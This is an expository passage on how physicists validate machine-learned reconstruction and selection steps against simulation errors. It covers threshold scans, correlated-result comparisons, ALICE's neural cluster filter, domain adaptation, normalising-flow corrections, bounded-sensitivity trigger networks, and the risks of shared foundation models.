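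To look for this effect, physicists run the network on a sample without any signal and plot the fraction of events it keeps against mass. The sample can be simulated or made up of real pairs that can't come from the decay, such as two particles from different collisions. The fraction may change with mass, but it should change smoothly.

Wang and colleagues took a precaution earlier in the process, when they trained a boosted decision tree to select J/ψ decays into an electron and a positron. This learned classifier combines many simple yes-or-no rules. Its background examples were real pairs with masses on either side of the J/ψ peak, so it could have used any input related to mass to separate signal from background. They therefore checked that no input was significantly correlated with mass in the background sample. This is sensible, but like plots of single inputs, it can miss combinations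 of inputs that correlate with mass, so the classifier's output needs the same check.

### Changing the threshold

Once an analyst corrects for efficiency and background, the result should not depend on how strict the selection was. Wang and colleagues used this to test their classifier on about 110,000 J/ψ decays from ruthenium–ruthenium and zirconium–zirconium collisions. The classifier gives each pair a score from 0 to 1. They raised the threshold from 0 to 0.9, which changed the efficiency by a factor of about ten. At each step, they divided the J/ψ count by the simulated efficiency.

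The corrected yield varied by less than 2%. Its statistical uncertainty without any threshold was about 1% for the whole sample, so the test could not have detected much smaller errors. Wang and colleagues repeated the test without correcting one input, the ratio of a particle's energy in the calorimeter to its momentum, whose simulated distribution visibly had the wrong shape. The yield then drifted by up to 29% at the strictest threshold.

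This test is powerful because it uses the real signal and does not require a list of possible simulation errors. A second comparison, between the predicted and measured significance of the signal at each threshold, also tested the background efficiency. Both comparisons showed agreement only with the correction.

However, every threshold uses the same tracks and the same loose initial selection, so the test cannot detect an error that affects all thresholds equally. If the real tracking efficiency were 5% lower than in simulation, all the corrected yields would be 5% too low and the plot would still be flat. Opposite errors at low and high momentum could also cancel in the total, leaving it flat.

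### Comparing the old and new results

When an experiment replaces a conventional algorithm with a learned step, it usually repeats an earlier measurement on the same data. Suppose the old result is 5.20 ± 0.10 and the new one is 5.28 ± 0.08, counting only statistical uncertainties. The analysts then have to decide whether a change of 0.08 is worrying.

If the results came from independent data, the expected spread of the difference would be √(0.10² + 0.08²) = 0.13. But most of the statistical fluctuation is common to both, so they should agree better than that. In *Systematic Errors*, the physicist Roger Barlow gives the general formula:

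σ_Δ² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂,

where ρ is the correlation between the two results. This is usually unknown, but it has a simple value if the new method is statistically efficient, meaning that no other unbiased method could get a smaller uncertainty from the same data. The old result must then equal the new one plus some unrelated noise. If the extra part were correlated with the new result, an analyst could use it to improve the new result further, which contradicts the assumption. The variances therefore subtract:

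σ_Δ = √(0.10² − 0.08²) = 0.06.

The observed change of 0.08 is 1.3 times the expected spread, which is unremarkable. A change of 0.20 would be 3.3 times the expected spread and would need an explanation, but the formula for independent data would give only 1.6 standard deviations, which would look like an ordinary fluctuation.

A neural network is not necessarily statistically efficient. When neither method is efficient, Barlow uses the smallest possible uncertainty, σ₀, to show that the expected spread lies between the difference and the sum of √(σ₁² − σ₀²) and √(σ₂² − σ₀²). If σ₀ were 0.07 here, the limits would be 0.03 and 0.11, and the change of 0.08 could be between 0.7 and 2.4 standard deviations. In that case it is better to measure the spread directly by resampling whole events, as in the comparison of track finders.

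The same subtraction applies when an analyst compares a subsample with the full dataset. If the result from the full dataset has an uncertainty of 0.08, the result from a random half of the data has an uncertainty of 0.113, and the two results should typically differ by 0.08.

As with the two particle-flow algorithms, the two results could agree and still share an error, such as the same loss of efficiency with lifetime.

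### What to do when a check passes or fails

Many analysts add the differences they find in such checks to the systematic uncertainty and describe the total as conservative. Barlow argues that a passed check should add nothing, because it is inconsistent to conclude that there is no effect and then include one. The practice also penalises analysts who make more checks. If an analyst with an uncertainty of 0.08 makes ten checks that each give a harmless difference of 0.06, adding them in quadrature raises the uncertainty to 0.21.

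Inflated uncertainties can also conceal problems, because results with large error bars agree with almost anything. Barlow warns physicists not to hide a "dodgy result" behind inflated uncertainties.

This doesn't apply to the altered simulations described earlier, which measure the effect of a known uncertainty. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) distinguishes the two cases by whether the analyst expects an effect and whether it is clear how far to vary the setting. If the jet energy scale is uncertain by 1%, shifting it by 1% should change the result, and that change is a genuine uncertainty. Moving a network's threshold from 0.7 to 0.6 is a check, because the size of the step is arbitrary and the corrected result should stay the same. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* makes the same point about loosening a selection. According to *Statistical Issues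 in Particle Physics*, BaBar, a former electron–positron experiment in California, added no uncertainty for a "blind check" that passed, but did add one for an "educated check", which measured a bias or correction.

If a check fails, Barlow advises looking for a mistake first in the check and then in the analysis. Adding the discrepancy to the uncertainty is a last resort, and his example shows why. The true energy in a calorimeter is y = x + 0.3x², where x is the recorded signal, but an analyst calibrates it with a straight line of slope 1.3 between x = 0 and x = 1. The analyst then fits each half of the range separately and gets slopes of 1.15 and 1.45, so the check fails because the true response is curved.

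If the analyst adds an uncertainty of 0.15 to the slope, the uncertainty is too large within the calibrated range, because the original line follows the points well there. At x = 5 it is far too small, because the line is wrong by about 6 units and the added uncertainty covers only 0.75. The same could happen if an analyst used a network that measures energies beyond its calibrated range.

### Deciding on the tests in advance

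A check can fail by chance even when the analysis is perfect. With 20 independent checks, the probability that at least one differs by more than two standard deviations is about 61%. Barlow suggests that a difference below one standard deviation surely passes and one above four surely fails. In between, the decision depends on how many checks there were and how plausible an effect is.

This leaves room for judgement, and physicists who already know the result may judge inconsistently. They may dismiss a difference of 2.5 standard deviations as chance if the new lifetime agrees with the accepted value, but investigate the same difference until they find a reason to change the analysis if the lifetime disagrees. They will then mostly correct errors that moved the result away from the accepted value. To avoid this, physicists can write down the checks, the subsamples and the criteria for failure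 before they see the result.

They can still compare two reconstructions without seeing the actual results. If the software adds the same secret number to both lifetimes, the old and new ones might appear as 7.31 and 7.39, which reveals the difference of 0.08 but not the lifetimes themselves.

The network's threshold should also be fixed in advance. If analysts try many thresholds on real data and keep the one with the strongest signal, they will probably pick one where the signal fluctuated upwards by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore chose their threshold of 0.7 from the expected significance, and noted that this risk is greatest for weak signals. The real signal's significance rose from 103 to 174, a value 25% higher than with conventional cuts.

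### ALICE's cluster network

Most learned steps in this field run on stored data, so physicists can correct a mistake and rerun the reconstruction. ALICE has tested a learned step that permanently deletes part of the data. The experiment's largest detector is a time projection chamber, a gas-filled tracker. Charged particles free electrons in the gas, the electrons drift to the ends of the chamber, and software groups the recorded charge into clusters.

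ALICE stores every lead collision, but it can't store everything the detector records. In high-rate running, its computing farm receives up to 900 GB of data a second, according to *Usage of GPUs for ALICE Reconstruction in the ALICE Online Compute farm* (2026), and compresses this to at most 170 GB. Even the compressed data can amount to 1–2 million GB a day, and *Efficient high performance computing with the ALICE Event Processing Nodes GPU-based farm* (2024) calls storing the raw data entirely impractical.

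Many clusters are useless for physics because they come from electronic noise or from low-momentum electrons that spiral through the chamber and leave long trails. *Neural network cluster finding for the ALICE TPC online GPU processing* (Sonnabend, 2026) describes a small network that scores each candidate cluster from 0 to 1 using the charge around it in three neighbouring rows of sensors. The software discards clusters below a threshold, and a second small network estimates the position, width and charge of the rest.

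Sonnabend tested the networks on raw lead-collision data that ALICE had kept, about 880,000 events, or 0.01% of the data from that running period. The table compares the results with those of the conventional cluster finder. The kaons in the table are short-lived neutral kaons that decay to two pions, and the lambdas decay to a proton and a pion.

| Threshold | Clusters removed | Tracks removed | Kaon yield | Lambda yield |
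|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7.0% | 1.8% | +0.78% | +0.54% |
| 0.05 | 11.2% | 3.1% | +0.54% | +0.38% |
| 0.10 | 18.1% | 5.7% | +0.25% | +0.11% |

The lambda peak did not change in position or width. The kaon peak became about 1% wider, and at the lowest threshold it moved closer to the accepted mass by up to 0.19 MeV. A third test used D⁰ mesons, which contain a charm quark and decay to a kaon and a pion. At the strictest threshold, the signal was as strong as with the conventional method, and the peak was 1.5 MeV narrower. Giacalone summarises these results as a reduction of up to 18% in stored clusters with no effect on the three mass peaks.

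The three peaks don't support the strictest threshold equally well. Sonnabend tuned the D⁰ selection on data reconstructed with the networks and then applied it to both methods. This may favour the networks, though tuning on conventional data gave a similar comparison. The results also fluctuated during tuning, and firm conclusions would need more data and a retrained selection.

The 0.10 threshold looks worse when judged by the tracks themselves. Most of the lost tracks had fewer than 20 clusters and low momentum, so analysts would have rejected them anyway. But the number of tracks with more than 60 clusters, a typical requirement for identifying particles, fell by 1.5%. Sonnabend says these tracks still exist and have only lost some of their clusters, but an analysis with that requirement would still reject them. Some well-fitted tracks did disappear, and Sonnabend calls the threshold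 excessively strong.

On 3 October 2025, ALICE used the method during live data taking for the first time, in two half-hour runs with proton collisions. ALICE (2026) describes this as its first neural network for real-time processing. The runs produced 9% and 11% less data for the same number of collisions, though part of the larger saving came from a noise setting that was accidentally too strict. Giacalone reports that two runs with lead collisions followed in June 2026. According to CERN's *Online use of AI within ALICE*, the method saves about 16% of disk space without observable losses in physics performance, and is expected to become the default when the upgraded LHC starts running.

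### Comparing filtered and unfiltered data

Once ALICE deletes a cluster, better software can't recover it later. Physicists can use scale factors to correct for an average loss if they know its size, but they can't restore a particular track. To measure the loss, they need a sample of unfiltered data that they can process with and without the filter.

ALICE's existing, conventional method for removing clusters first reconstructs tracks during data taking and protects all clusters close to a track that is useful for physics. It then removes unprotected clusters near spiralling tracks. *Improvements of the ALICE GPU TPC tracking and GPU framework* (Rohr, 2025) tests this method by comparing tracks reconstructed directly from raw data with tracks from the same data after compression.

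After an improvement to the track finder in 2025, the comparison showed a small loss of tracks above 200 MeV, where the filter should have removed nothing. The new software was better at finding spiralling tracks, so it removed more clusters around them. Some of these clusters had helped to start a good track but were not part of the final track, and the software had not protected them. The problem had probably existed before but was too small to notice.

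A second, more serious problem was that the filter deleted parts of some tracks that the reconstruction run during data taking had missed. The later, more careful reconstruction used looser requirements and could otherwise have found these tracks. ALICE fixed both problems and widened the protected regions. Matching between the chamber and the inner tracker was then slightly better with filtered data than with raw data, because fewer stray clusters interfered with track finding.

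Both problems appeared because other software had changed, not because the filter's basic rule was flawed, and neither involved a neural network. The neural network could have similar problems, and it has the disadvantage of rejecting clusters before any tracks exist, so it can't first protect the ones that belong to a good track. ALICE would need to repeat the comparison after each significant change to the network or the track finder, using raw data recorded throughout the running period, since noise and detector conditions also change.

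The unfiltered sample must also contain a long enough continuous stretch of data for calibration. Electric charge that builds up in the gas distorts the paths of the drifting electrons. ALICE corrects for this with a calibration that needs about three seconds of continuous data, or about a thousand consecutive time frames of 2.8 milliseconds each. The raw data available to Sonnabend contained no stretch that long, so the distortion correction still came from the conventional cluster finder and has not been tested with the new one.

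### What an unchanged peak leaves untested

A mass peak combines particles with many momenta, directions and decay distances, so a large loss in a small group barely changes it. If 2% of kaons decay to a very slow pion and the filter loses 20% of these, the total yield falls by 0.4%. In Sonnabend's table, the kaon yield is about 0.5% lower at the strictest threshold than at the loosest, and the lambda yield about 0.4% lower. Both yields are still higher than with the conventional method. The thesis gives no uncertainties for them, but all the settings used the same events, so the decline could be a small but real loss.

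Plotting the ratio of filtered to unfiltered yields against momentum, angle and decay distance would be more informative. If the ratio falls with decay distance, an analysis could get the right number of kaons and still measure too short a lifetime, as in the first example.

The three peaks also contain only certain kinds of track. Kaons and lambdas usually travel some centimetres before they decay, so their peaks test moderately displaced tracks. In simulation, the networks also maintained or improved the efficiency for tracks from secondary particles. But the peaks provide little information about particles that decay inside the chamber, whose inner edge is about 85 cm from the beam. They also don't test light nuclei, which leave much more charge, or hypothetical particles that would leave much less. The filter learned from simulation to reject clusters from the steep tracks of spiralling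 electrons. An unusual particle that leaves similar clusters would be at particular risk of losing them. Sonnabend leaves open whether other measurements will need further tuning and calls for tests across the whole collaboration.

Rare particles are the hardest to check. If a decay occurs 100,000 times in a full running period, a 0.01% sample of the raw data contains about ten examples. A filter that spoiled 10% of them would affect about one. To show with 95% confidence that the loss is below 1%, physicists need about 300 tracks of the right kind with none lost.

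For such cases, physicists can insert simulated tracks into the unfiltered data and then run the filter. This gives them as many examples as they need, but the network was also trained on simulation, so the inserted tracks could have the same errors in cluster shape as the training data. Real tracks with similar geometry would help test for this. Cosmic-ray muons, for example, can cross the chamber far from the collision point and at unusual angles. If ALICE kept the raw signals from some of these muons, it could measure how many of their clusters the network deletes.

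## Training and correction methods that reduce reliance on the simulation

All the checks so far test a network after training. Physicists can also try to prevent errors earlier by changing how they train the network or by correcting the simulated events. These methods can reduce the difference between simulation and data, but they add their own assumptions. A network trained to behave the same way on real and simulated events may also pass a comparison of the two even if its reconstruction is wrong.

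### Penalising features that reveal the simulation

Domain adaptation uses real events in training, even though nobody knows the correct answers for them. In the most common version, the first layers of a network turn each event into a set of internal features, and two smaller networks read those features. The task network learns the physics, such as the type of particle, from simulated events. The domain network learns to guess whether an event is real or simulated. Training adjusts the shared first layers to help the task network and hinder the domain network, so these layers minimise

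task error − λ × domain error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the method works, the domain network ends up guessing, with an accuracy of 50%.

An early test in particle physics came from MINERvA, a neutrino experiment at Fermilab with targets of different materials, including carbon, iron and lead. To compare these materials, physicists must know which one each neutrino interacted in. Perdue, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing model bias in a deep learning classifier*, trained an image network to find where the interaction took place. In place of real data, they used a second simulation with altered physics, including changes to the neutrino beam and to the way particles interact before they leave the nucleus. They hid this simulation's correct answers during training and used them afterwards to grade the network.

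Domain adaptation recovered some of the performance the network otherwise lost on the altered events. Because the correct answers for these events were known, this is better evidence than a plot showing agreement between real and simulated outputs. But the alterations concerned the physics of the interactions, so the test provides little evidence about errors in the simulated detector.

Experiments have since used the method with real data. CMS applied it to a network that identifies tau leptons from their decays to hadrons. According to *Identification of tau leptons using a convolutional neural network with domain adaptation* (2025), badly simulated inputs are worth keeping because they still help to identify taus, and because adaptation can discourage the network from using the combinations that the simulation gets wrong while leaving it free to use the others. The paper explains that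 the scale factors can then be closer to 1. The main difficulty is finding real collisions with enough genuine taus and a well-understood background.

A scale factor closer to 1 isn't necessarily more precise. An analyst can correct for a factor of 0.90 ± 0.02 almost as well as for one of 0.98 ± 0.02. A factor closer to 1 helps more where physicists can't measure it, for example at very high momentum, because a network that needs little correction in the control region may also need little outside it, though this is an assumption. Physicists also have to measure the factors with events they did not use for the adaptation, since training has already pushed the real and simulated events in the adaptation sample closer together.

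Two cosmic-ray experiments use domain-adversarial training. *A Multimodal Domain-Adversarial Network for Fragmentation Background Suppression* (2026) describes a classifier for AMS, a detector on the International Space Station, that rejects background from nuclei that break up. Its task network learns only from simulation, while its domain network compares simulated events with flight data. *Isotropic diffuse gamma-ray flux limits from Carpet-3 experiment data using neural networks* (2026) uses the method to separate air showers started by gamma rays from those started by nuclei.

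### How adaptation can remove information or hide an error

Carpet-3 illustrates the risk. Gamma-ray showers contain few muons, so the number of muons is one of the best ways to recognise them, but simulations describe it poorly. If the penalty is too strong, the network may learn to ignore muons. It would then treat real and simulated showers alike but be worse at finding gamma rays.

A difference in the mix of events can cause the same loss even if the simulation is perfect. Suppose half of the simulated showers come from gamma rays and half from nuclei, while nearly all real ones come from nuclei. A domain network could label every gamma-ray shower as simulated and every other shower as real, and be right 75% of the time. The shared layers could reduce this to 50% only by discarding the information that separates gamma rays from nuclei. To avoid this, physicists can give the domain network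 a simulated sample with the same mix as the data, if they know that mix.

Physicists measuring a spectrum usually don't know beforehand whether it matches the simulated one. Kharuk (2026), in *Safe Domain Adaptation for Physics*, studied this problem with a toy detector of nine stations that record air showers. A network learned to estimate shower energies from 40,000 simulated events with a flat energy spectrum. Another 30,000 simulated events stood in for real data, and Kharuk could vary their pulse shape, how quickly their signal falls with distance from the centre of the shower, and their energy spectrum.

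Standard adaptation handled the first two changes as long as the energy spectra in the domain comparison were the same. When the spectra differed, it pulled the reconstructed spectrum towards the simulated one. The domain network compares only the overall distributions of internal features, which depend on the energies as well as the detector. If real showers have an average energy of 60 units and simulated ones 50, even a perfect energy estimate distinguishes the two samples. The shared layers can remove this difference by shifting the reconstructed average for real showers towards 50. The domain network's accuracy would then fall towards 50%, as it does when adaptation succeeds, but the previously correct average would be wrong by up to 10 units.

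This resembles prior dependence, but it comes from the spectrum used in the domain comparison, so training the energy estimate on a flat spectrum doesn't prevent it.

Kharuk's remedy is to weight the simulated events in the domain comparison until their spectrum matches the real one. The real spectrum is unknown, so the method uses the reconstruction network's estimate and updates the weights during training. It can then repeat the training, starting from the improved spectrum. If a problem affects only the recorded pulses, the domain network can instead take the features of each pulse as input, before the reconstruction network combines them into an energy, which makes the domain network less able to change the spectrum.

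The strength λ is also hard to choose, because real events have no correct answers for testing different settings. Kharuk trains several copies of the network from different random starting points and prefers settings for which their outputs agree. In every toy case, the chosen setting had an error within 25% of the best available. That is encouraging, but the copies can agree because they share an error, and a real detector may differ from its simulation in more complicated ways than the toy did.

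Before using an adapted network, physicists should therefore check that it hasn't lost too much performance on simulated events, and that it can recover several known spectra that differ from the one used for adaptation. As with training a network to agree on two event generators, a smaller difference between two samples doesn't prove a smaller error.

### Correcting simulated showers with a normalising flow

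Another option is to correct the simulated inputs and leave the network unchanged. This makes the simulated efficiency more realistic, as the counting formula requires, but doesn't make the network better at recognising particles.

CMS does this for electromagnetic showers with a normalising flow, a network that converts one distribution into another in reversible steps. The version in *One flow to correct them all* uses a single flow with a switch that can be set to "simulation" or "data". It works as follows:

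1. Train the flow on real and simulated showers together. With the switch in the matching position, it learns to convert either sample into the same simple distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions. Training maximises the probability that the flow assigns to the showers it sees.
2. Take a simulated shower and convert it with the switch set to "simulation".
3. Move the switch to "data" and run the flow backwards. The result is the corrected shower.

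With one input, the flow matches percentiles. Suppose shower widths follow bell curves, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 in the simulation, and a mean of 10.4 and a standard deviation of 1.2 in real data. A simulated width of 11 is one standard deviation above the mean, so the flow changes it to 11.6. With many inputs, the flow also adjusts how they vary together.

The original test used invented data and simulation with four quantities to correct. A classifier could separate the two samples with an AUC of 0.88 before the correction and 0.52 after it. The distributions then agreed to within 1–2% except in their tails, and the correlation coefficients agreed to within about 0.01.

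Some of the CMS inputs measure the activity around a shower. For these inputs, many showers have a value of exactly zero, and the other values form a long tail, separated from zero by a gap. A flow works with smooth distributions, so CMS replaces the zeros with random values that fill part of the gap and reverses this step afterwards. For one of these inputs, the correction still left 0.015% of simulated showers with values that no real shower can have.

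CMS takes its control sample from Z bosons that decay to an electron and a positron, using the tag-and-probe method and requiring the pair to have a combined mass of 80–100 GeV. According to *Calibration of electromagnetic shower features in the CMS calorimeter with machine-learning techniques*, other processes make up only about 0.1% of the sample, and less than 1% even in the tails that matter for the correction. This purity is essential because the flow learns from individual showers, so CMS can't subtract a background afterwards, as it would in a histogram.

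CMS judged the result by the score of its particle-identification algorithm, which combines all the corrected inputs. One measure of the difference between the scores in real and simulated data fell by a factor of about 19 in the central calorimeter, and by factors of 7 and 12 at the two ends. The agreement also held when CMS divided the showers by momentum, direction and surrounding activity, so the overall agreement doesn't seem to come from errors that cancel.

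The alternative is to weight the simulated showers with a classifier, as described earlier. This method matched the score about as well overall, and better at both ends. Unlike the flow, it leaves the properties of each shower unchanged, so it can't create impossible ones. But it slightly distorts the momentum and angle distributions, by up to a few per cent, and it makes the simulated sample less useful statistically. The effective number of events is

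(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

If half the showers in a sample of 10,000 have a weight of 0.5 and half have a weight of 1.5, the sample has the statistical precision of only 8,000 unweighted showers. CMS left two inputs from the outer calorimeter out of the weighting because they disagreed so badly with data, but the normalizing flow corrected both.

The size of the corrections for those two inputs also helped CMS find that its simulation used the wrong noise thresholds in the outer calorimeter, and the collaboration fixed this in the next version. If a correction is large, it's usually better to look for the cause than to rely on the correction indefinitely.

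### From electrons to photons in a Higgs measurement

The CMS Collaboration (2025) used the flow to count Higgs bosons that decay to two photons in *Measurements of inclusive and differential Higgs boson production cross sections*. CMS trained the flow on electrons from Z decays, reconstructed as if they were photons, because no equally large and pure sample of photons is available.

Electrons and photons produce similar but not identical showers, because an electron bends in the magnetic field and can radiate before it reaches the calorimeter. The collaboration therefore tested the correction on real photons from Z boson decays to two muons and a photon. Data and simulation agreed within their uncertainties. This is the most important check in the analysis because it tests whether a correction derived from electrons also works for photons.

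After correction, the photon-identification scores of the Z electrons still differed between data and simulation by an average of 1.7% in the central calorimeter and 2.0% at the ends. The flow made the simulation more accurate, but CMS continued to measure efficiency scale factors for the photon selection.

The measured cross section was 74 femtobarns, with a statistical uncertainty of 11 and a systematic uncertainty of about 5, and the prediction was 67.8 ± 3.8. This agreement is not a meaningful test of the flow, because a 2% error would be undetectable given the 15% statistical uncertainty.

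Matching distributions is enough to predict how many showers pass a selection, but it doesn't show that any particular shower now has the right shape. Many different changes to individual showers would produce the same corrected distribution, and the flow applies only one of them. CMS also warns that a flow could violate conservation of energy and momentum if physicists used it to correct particle momenta. Physicists must apply the flow before any selection on the corrected inputs, because the correction can change which showers pass.

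### Networks that report an uncertainty

Some networks return an uncertainty with each estimate. A common way to train them is to minimise the average of

(z − f)² / (2σ²) + ln σ,

where z is the true value, f is the network's estimate and σ is its stated uncertainty. If σ is too small, the first term becomes large whenever the estimate is wrong. If σ is too large, the second term grows. The best choice is the typical size of the error for events with similar signals.

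A Bayesian neural network adds a second kind of uncertainty. Each of its weights has a range of plausible values instead of a single one. Physicists run it many times with different weights drawn from these ranges, and the estimates spread out more where the training examples left the answer unclear. The total is

σ_total² = average of σ² + variance of f between runs.

ATLAS has tested a Bayesian network for calibrating clusters in its calorimeter. The network takes properties of a cluster, such as its energy, position and shape, and learns from simulation how the recorded energy relates to the energy the particles deposited. It also gives an uncertainty, which can help an analyst identify clusters that are hard to calibrate or regions where more training examples would help. The Gaussian Ansatz described earlier also gives a resolution for each jet.

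None of these uncertainties covers an error in the simulation, because the network learns the size of its errors from simulated events. Suppose the real calorimeter records 5% less energy than the simulated one. A real 100 GeV cluster then looks exactly like a simulated 95 GeV cluster, and the network might return 95 ± 8 GeV, with the same uncertainty it would give the simulated cluster.

For a single cluster, the 5 GeV error is smaller than the stated uncertainty and does little harm. But if an analyst averages 10,000 such clusters, the random uncertainty on the average falls to 0.08 GeV, while the error stays at 5 GeV, about 60 times as large. A larger training sample would make the runs of the Bayesian network agree more closely with each other, but still on the same wrong value.

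Pulls calculated in simulation would not reveal the problem either. Physicists need real particles whose energy is known independently, such as isolated charged hadrons, whose momentum the tracker measures separately. If the average pull for these hadrons is well below zero, the stated uncertainties omit some source of error.

It would help if the network's uncertainty estimate increased for inputs unlike anything in its training sample. Kharuk points out that an ordinary network's output does not show when an input is of this kind. A Bayesian network's output may vary more from run to run for such inputs, but this is not guaranteed.

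### Networks with bounded sensitivity

Retraining on perturbed events can make a network more stable, but only against the kinds of change included in the retraining. Developers can instead build a network so that a small change in its input can't cause a large change in its output. LHCb uses such networks in its trigger to select decays of particles that contain bottom or charm quarks. Stability is particularly valuable there because the detector's condition changes during a run and the experiment can't recover events that the trigger has rejected.

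If x and x′ are two versions of an event, the output g satisfies

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ λ × (|x₁ − x₁′| + |x₂ − x₂′| + …).

Here λ is a limit the developers choose in advance, unrelated to the λ of domain adaptation. They enforce it by rescaling the weights in every layer so that the layers together can't magnify a difference by more than λ. They otherwise train the network as usual, on simulated signal and background.

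The same construction can keep the score from falling as a chosen input increases. For LHCb, natural choices are a particle's transverse momentum and its distance from the collision point, since the decays of interest usually produce large values of both. The developers add λ times each chosen input to the output. If one of these inputs increases by 1, g can fall by at most λ while the added term rises by λ, so the total can't fall. The trigger will then never reject an event that differs from an accepted one only in having a larger displacement. An unrestricted network might reject such an event if its training sample contained few highly displaced particles.

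The limit is a mathematical property of the network, so it holds for real events as well as simulated ones. It can be used to calculate the largest possible loss of efficiency. Suppose λ is 2 and three inputs are each wrong by at most 0.01. The score can then change by at most 0.06, so if 2% of the wanted events have scores less than 0.06 above the threshold, the efficiency can fall by at most two percentage points. The calculation also has to allow for the added terms for displacement and momentum, because with them the score can change by up to twice as much for those inputs.

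With 200 inputs instead of three, the same errors could change the score by 4, which might cover its whole range. The guarantee is therefore most useful for a network with a few well-chosen inputs, like those in LHCb's trigger. Its usefulness also depends on how the developers scale the inputs, because an error of 0.01 could be negligible for one quantity and large for another.

The guarantee covers only small changes to the inputs. If a dead sensor causes the software to lose a track, the trigger may receive completely different inputs or none at all. Physicists still have to measure the efficiency in data, including how it varies with decay time, because a network that selects displaced particles more often would otherwise make a measured lifetime too long.

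### Pretraining on real or simulated collisions

A growing number of researchers first train one large model on a broad sample, then adapt it to particular tasks. Whether this reduces reliance on the simulation depends mostly on what the broad sample contains.

A model can learn from real collisions, whose true particle types and energies are unknown, by predicting a hidden part of an event from the rest. This teaches it how signals in the actual detector vary together, including noise and faults that the simulation omits. To learn particle types or true energies, it still needs labelled examples, which normally come from simulation. An error in the simulated energy scale can therefore still enter the model during this second stage of training. The real sample also contains only events that the trigger kept, so it has few examples of anything the trigger tends to miss.

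Simulated collisions are labelled with the correct answers, and physicists can generate as many rare events as their computing resources allow. But a model first trained on simulation learns internal features that describe the simulated detector. If the later training also uses simulation, the model gets no information about how the real detector differs.

In *Machine-learned particle flow as a foundation model for collider physics*, Mokhtar, Pata and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of a version of MLPF trained on 25 million simulated events for proposed electron–positron detectors. They then used its internal features to identify the flavour of jets, estimate jet energies and estimate missing momentum. Adding the features from this one shared model improved all three tasks. For missing momentum, a single layer with 129 parameters, using only those features, did better than an established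 type of network with about 35 times as many parameters.

The model's features already separated bottom jets from light ones, although it had never received flavour labels. Useful information can evidently pass from reconstruction into unplanned tasks, and an artefact of the simulation could pass into all of them in the same way. The study used the same simulated detector for the three tasks and for the tests, so it could not show whether this happens with real data. The 2026 paper *Transfer Learning Across Fast- and Full-Simulation Domains in High-Energy Physics* studies what happens when the simulation changes, and notes that systematic work on very different simulations is still limited.

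Kakati, Murnane and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Particle Physics*, trained single models on 1,302 tasks, using 88.9 million simulated events with one jet each. The models convert between seven kinds of information, including tracks, calorimeter cells and true particles, so they can run as either a reconstruction or a simulation. One of them outperformed a leading particle-flow algorithm on many measures. The models still produce tracks, clusters and particles as intermediate outputs, so physicists can inspect and calibrate each separately.

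Using one model for both simulation and reconstruction would weaken a closure test. If the model had wrongly learned that a certain particle leaves 5% less energy than it really does, it could simulate too small a signal and then convert that signal back to the correct energy. The test would pass, even though the model would overestimate the energies of real particles. Physicists would need to simulate the test events with a separate program, such as Geant4.

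### The CERN–Mistral plan and shared errors

On 15 October 2026, CERN and the French AI company Mistral signed a statement of intent to develop a "Large Physics Model". CERN says they will train it on billions of simulated proton–proton collisions at the LHC. The single pretrained model is intended to reconstruct collisions, identify particles, flag unexpected signals and evaluate designs for future detectors. Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) reports that it is meant to replace today's specialised reconstruction algorithms, and that the partners gave no timeline or budget.

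EconoTimes' *CERN and Mistral AI Agree to Develop a Model for Collider Research* (2026) points out that the announcement also left open how they will choose and prepare the simulated events. For bias, this choice matters more than the number of events. Training on billions of collisions from one event generator and one detector model would nearly eliminate random training errors but leave every error in those two models in place. Varying both would help, but only within the range of the variations.

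A shared model could also give many analyses the same error. If it returned jet energies that were 1% too low, a jet cross section, a top-quark mass and a search based on missing momentum could all be wrong. Separate specialised networks can share errors too, especially if they learn from the same simulation, but their accidental training errors are less likely to coincide.

This matters most when physicists combine results. If four measurements of the same quantity each have an independent uncertainty of 1%, their average has an uncertainty of 0.5%. If instead each has a shared part of 0.8% and an independent part of 0.6%, the uncertainty on the average is

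√(0.8² + 0.6²/4) = 0.85%.

An analyst who treated the four as independent would quote 0.5%, which is much too small. The analyst could not catch the mistake by checking whether the four agree, because the shared part moves them all together. If both ATLAS and CMS adopted the model, even comparing their results would become a weaker check, although their detectors would still differ.

Most CMS analyses already use the same particle-flow reconstruction, and ATLAS and CMS both use Geant4 and several of the same generators. With a common model, physicists who find an error can correct it once for everybody. But each new version could change the efficiencies and energy scales of many analyses at once, and every affected calibration would have to be repeated before analysts could use that version.
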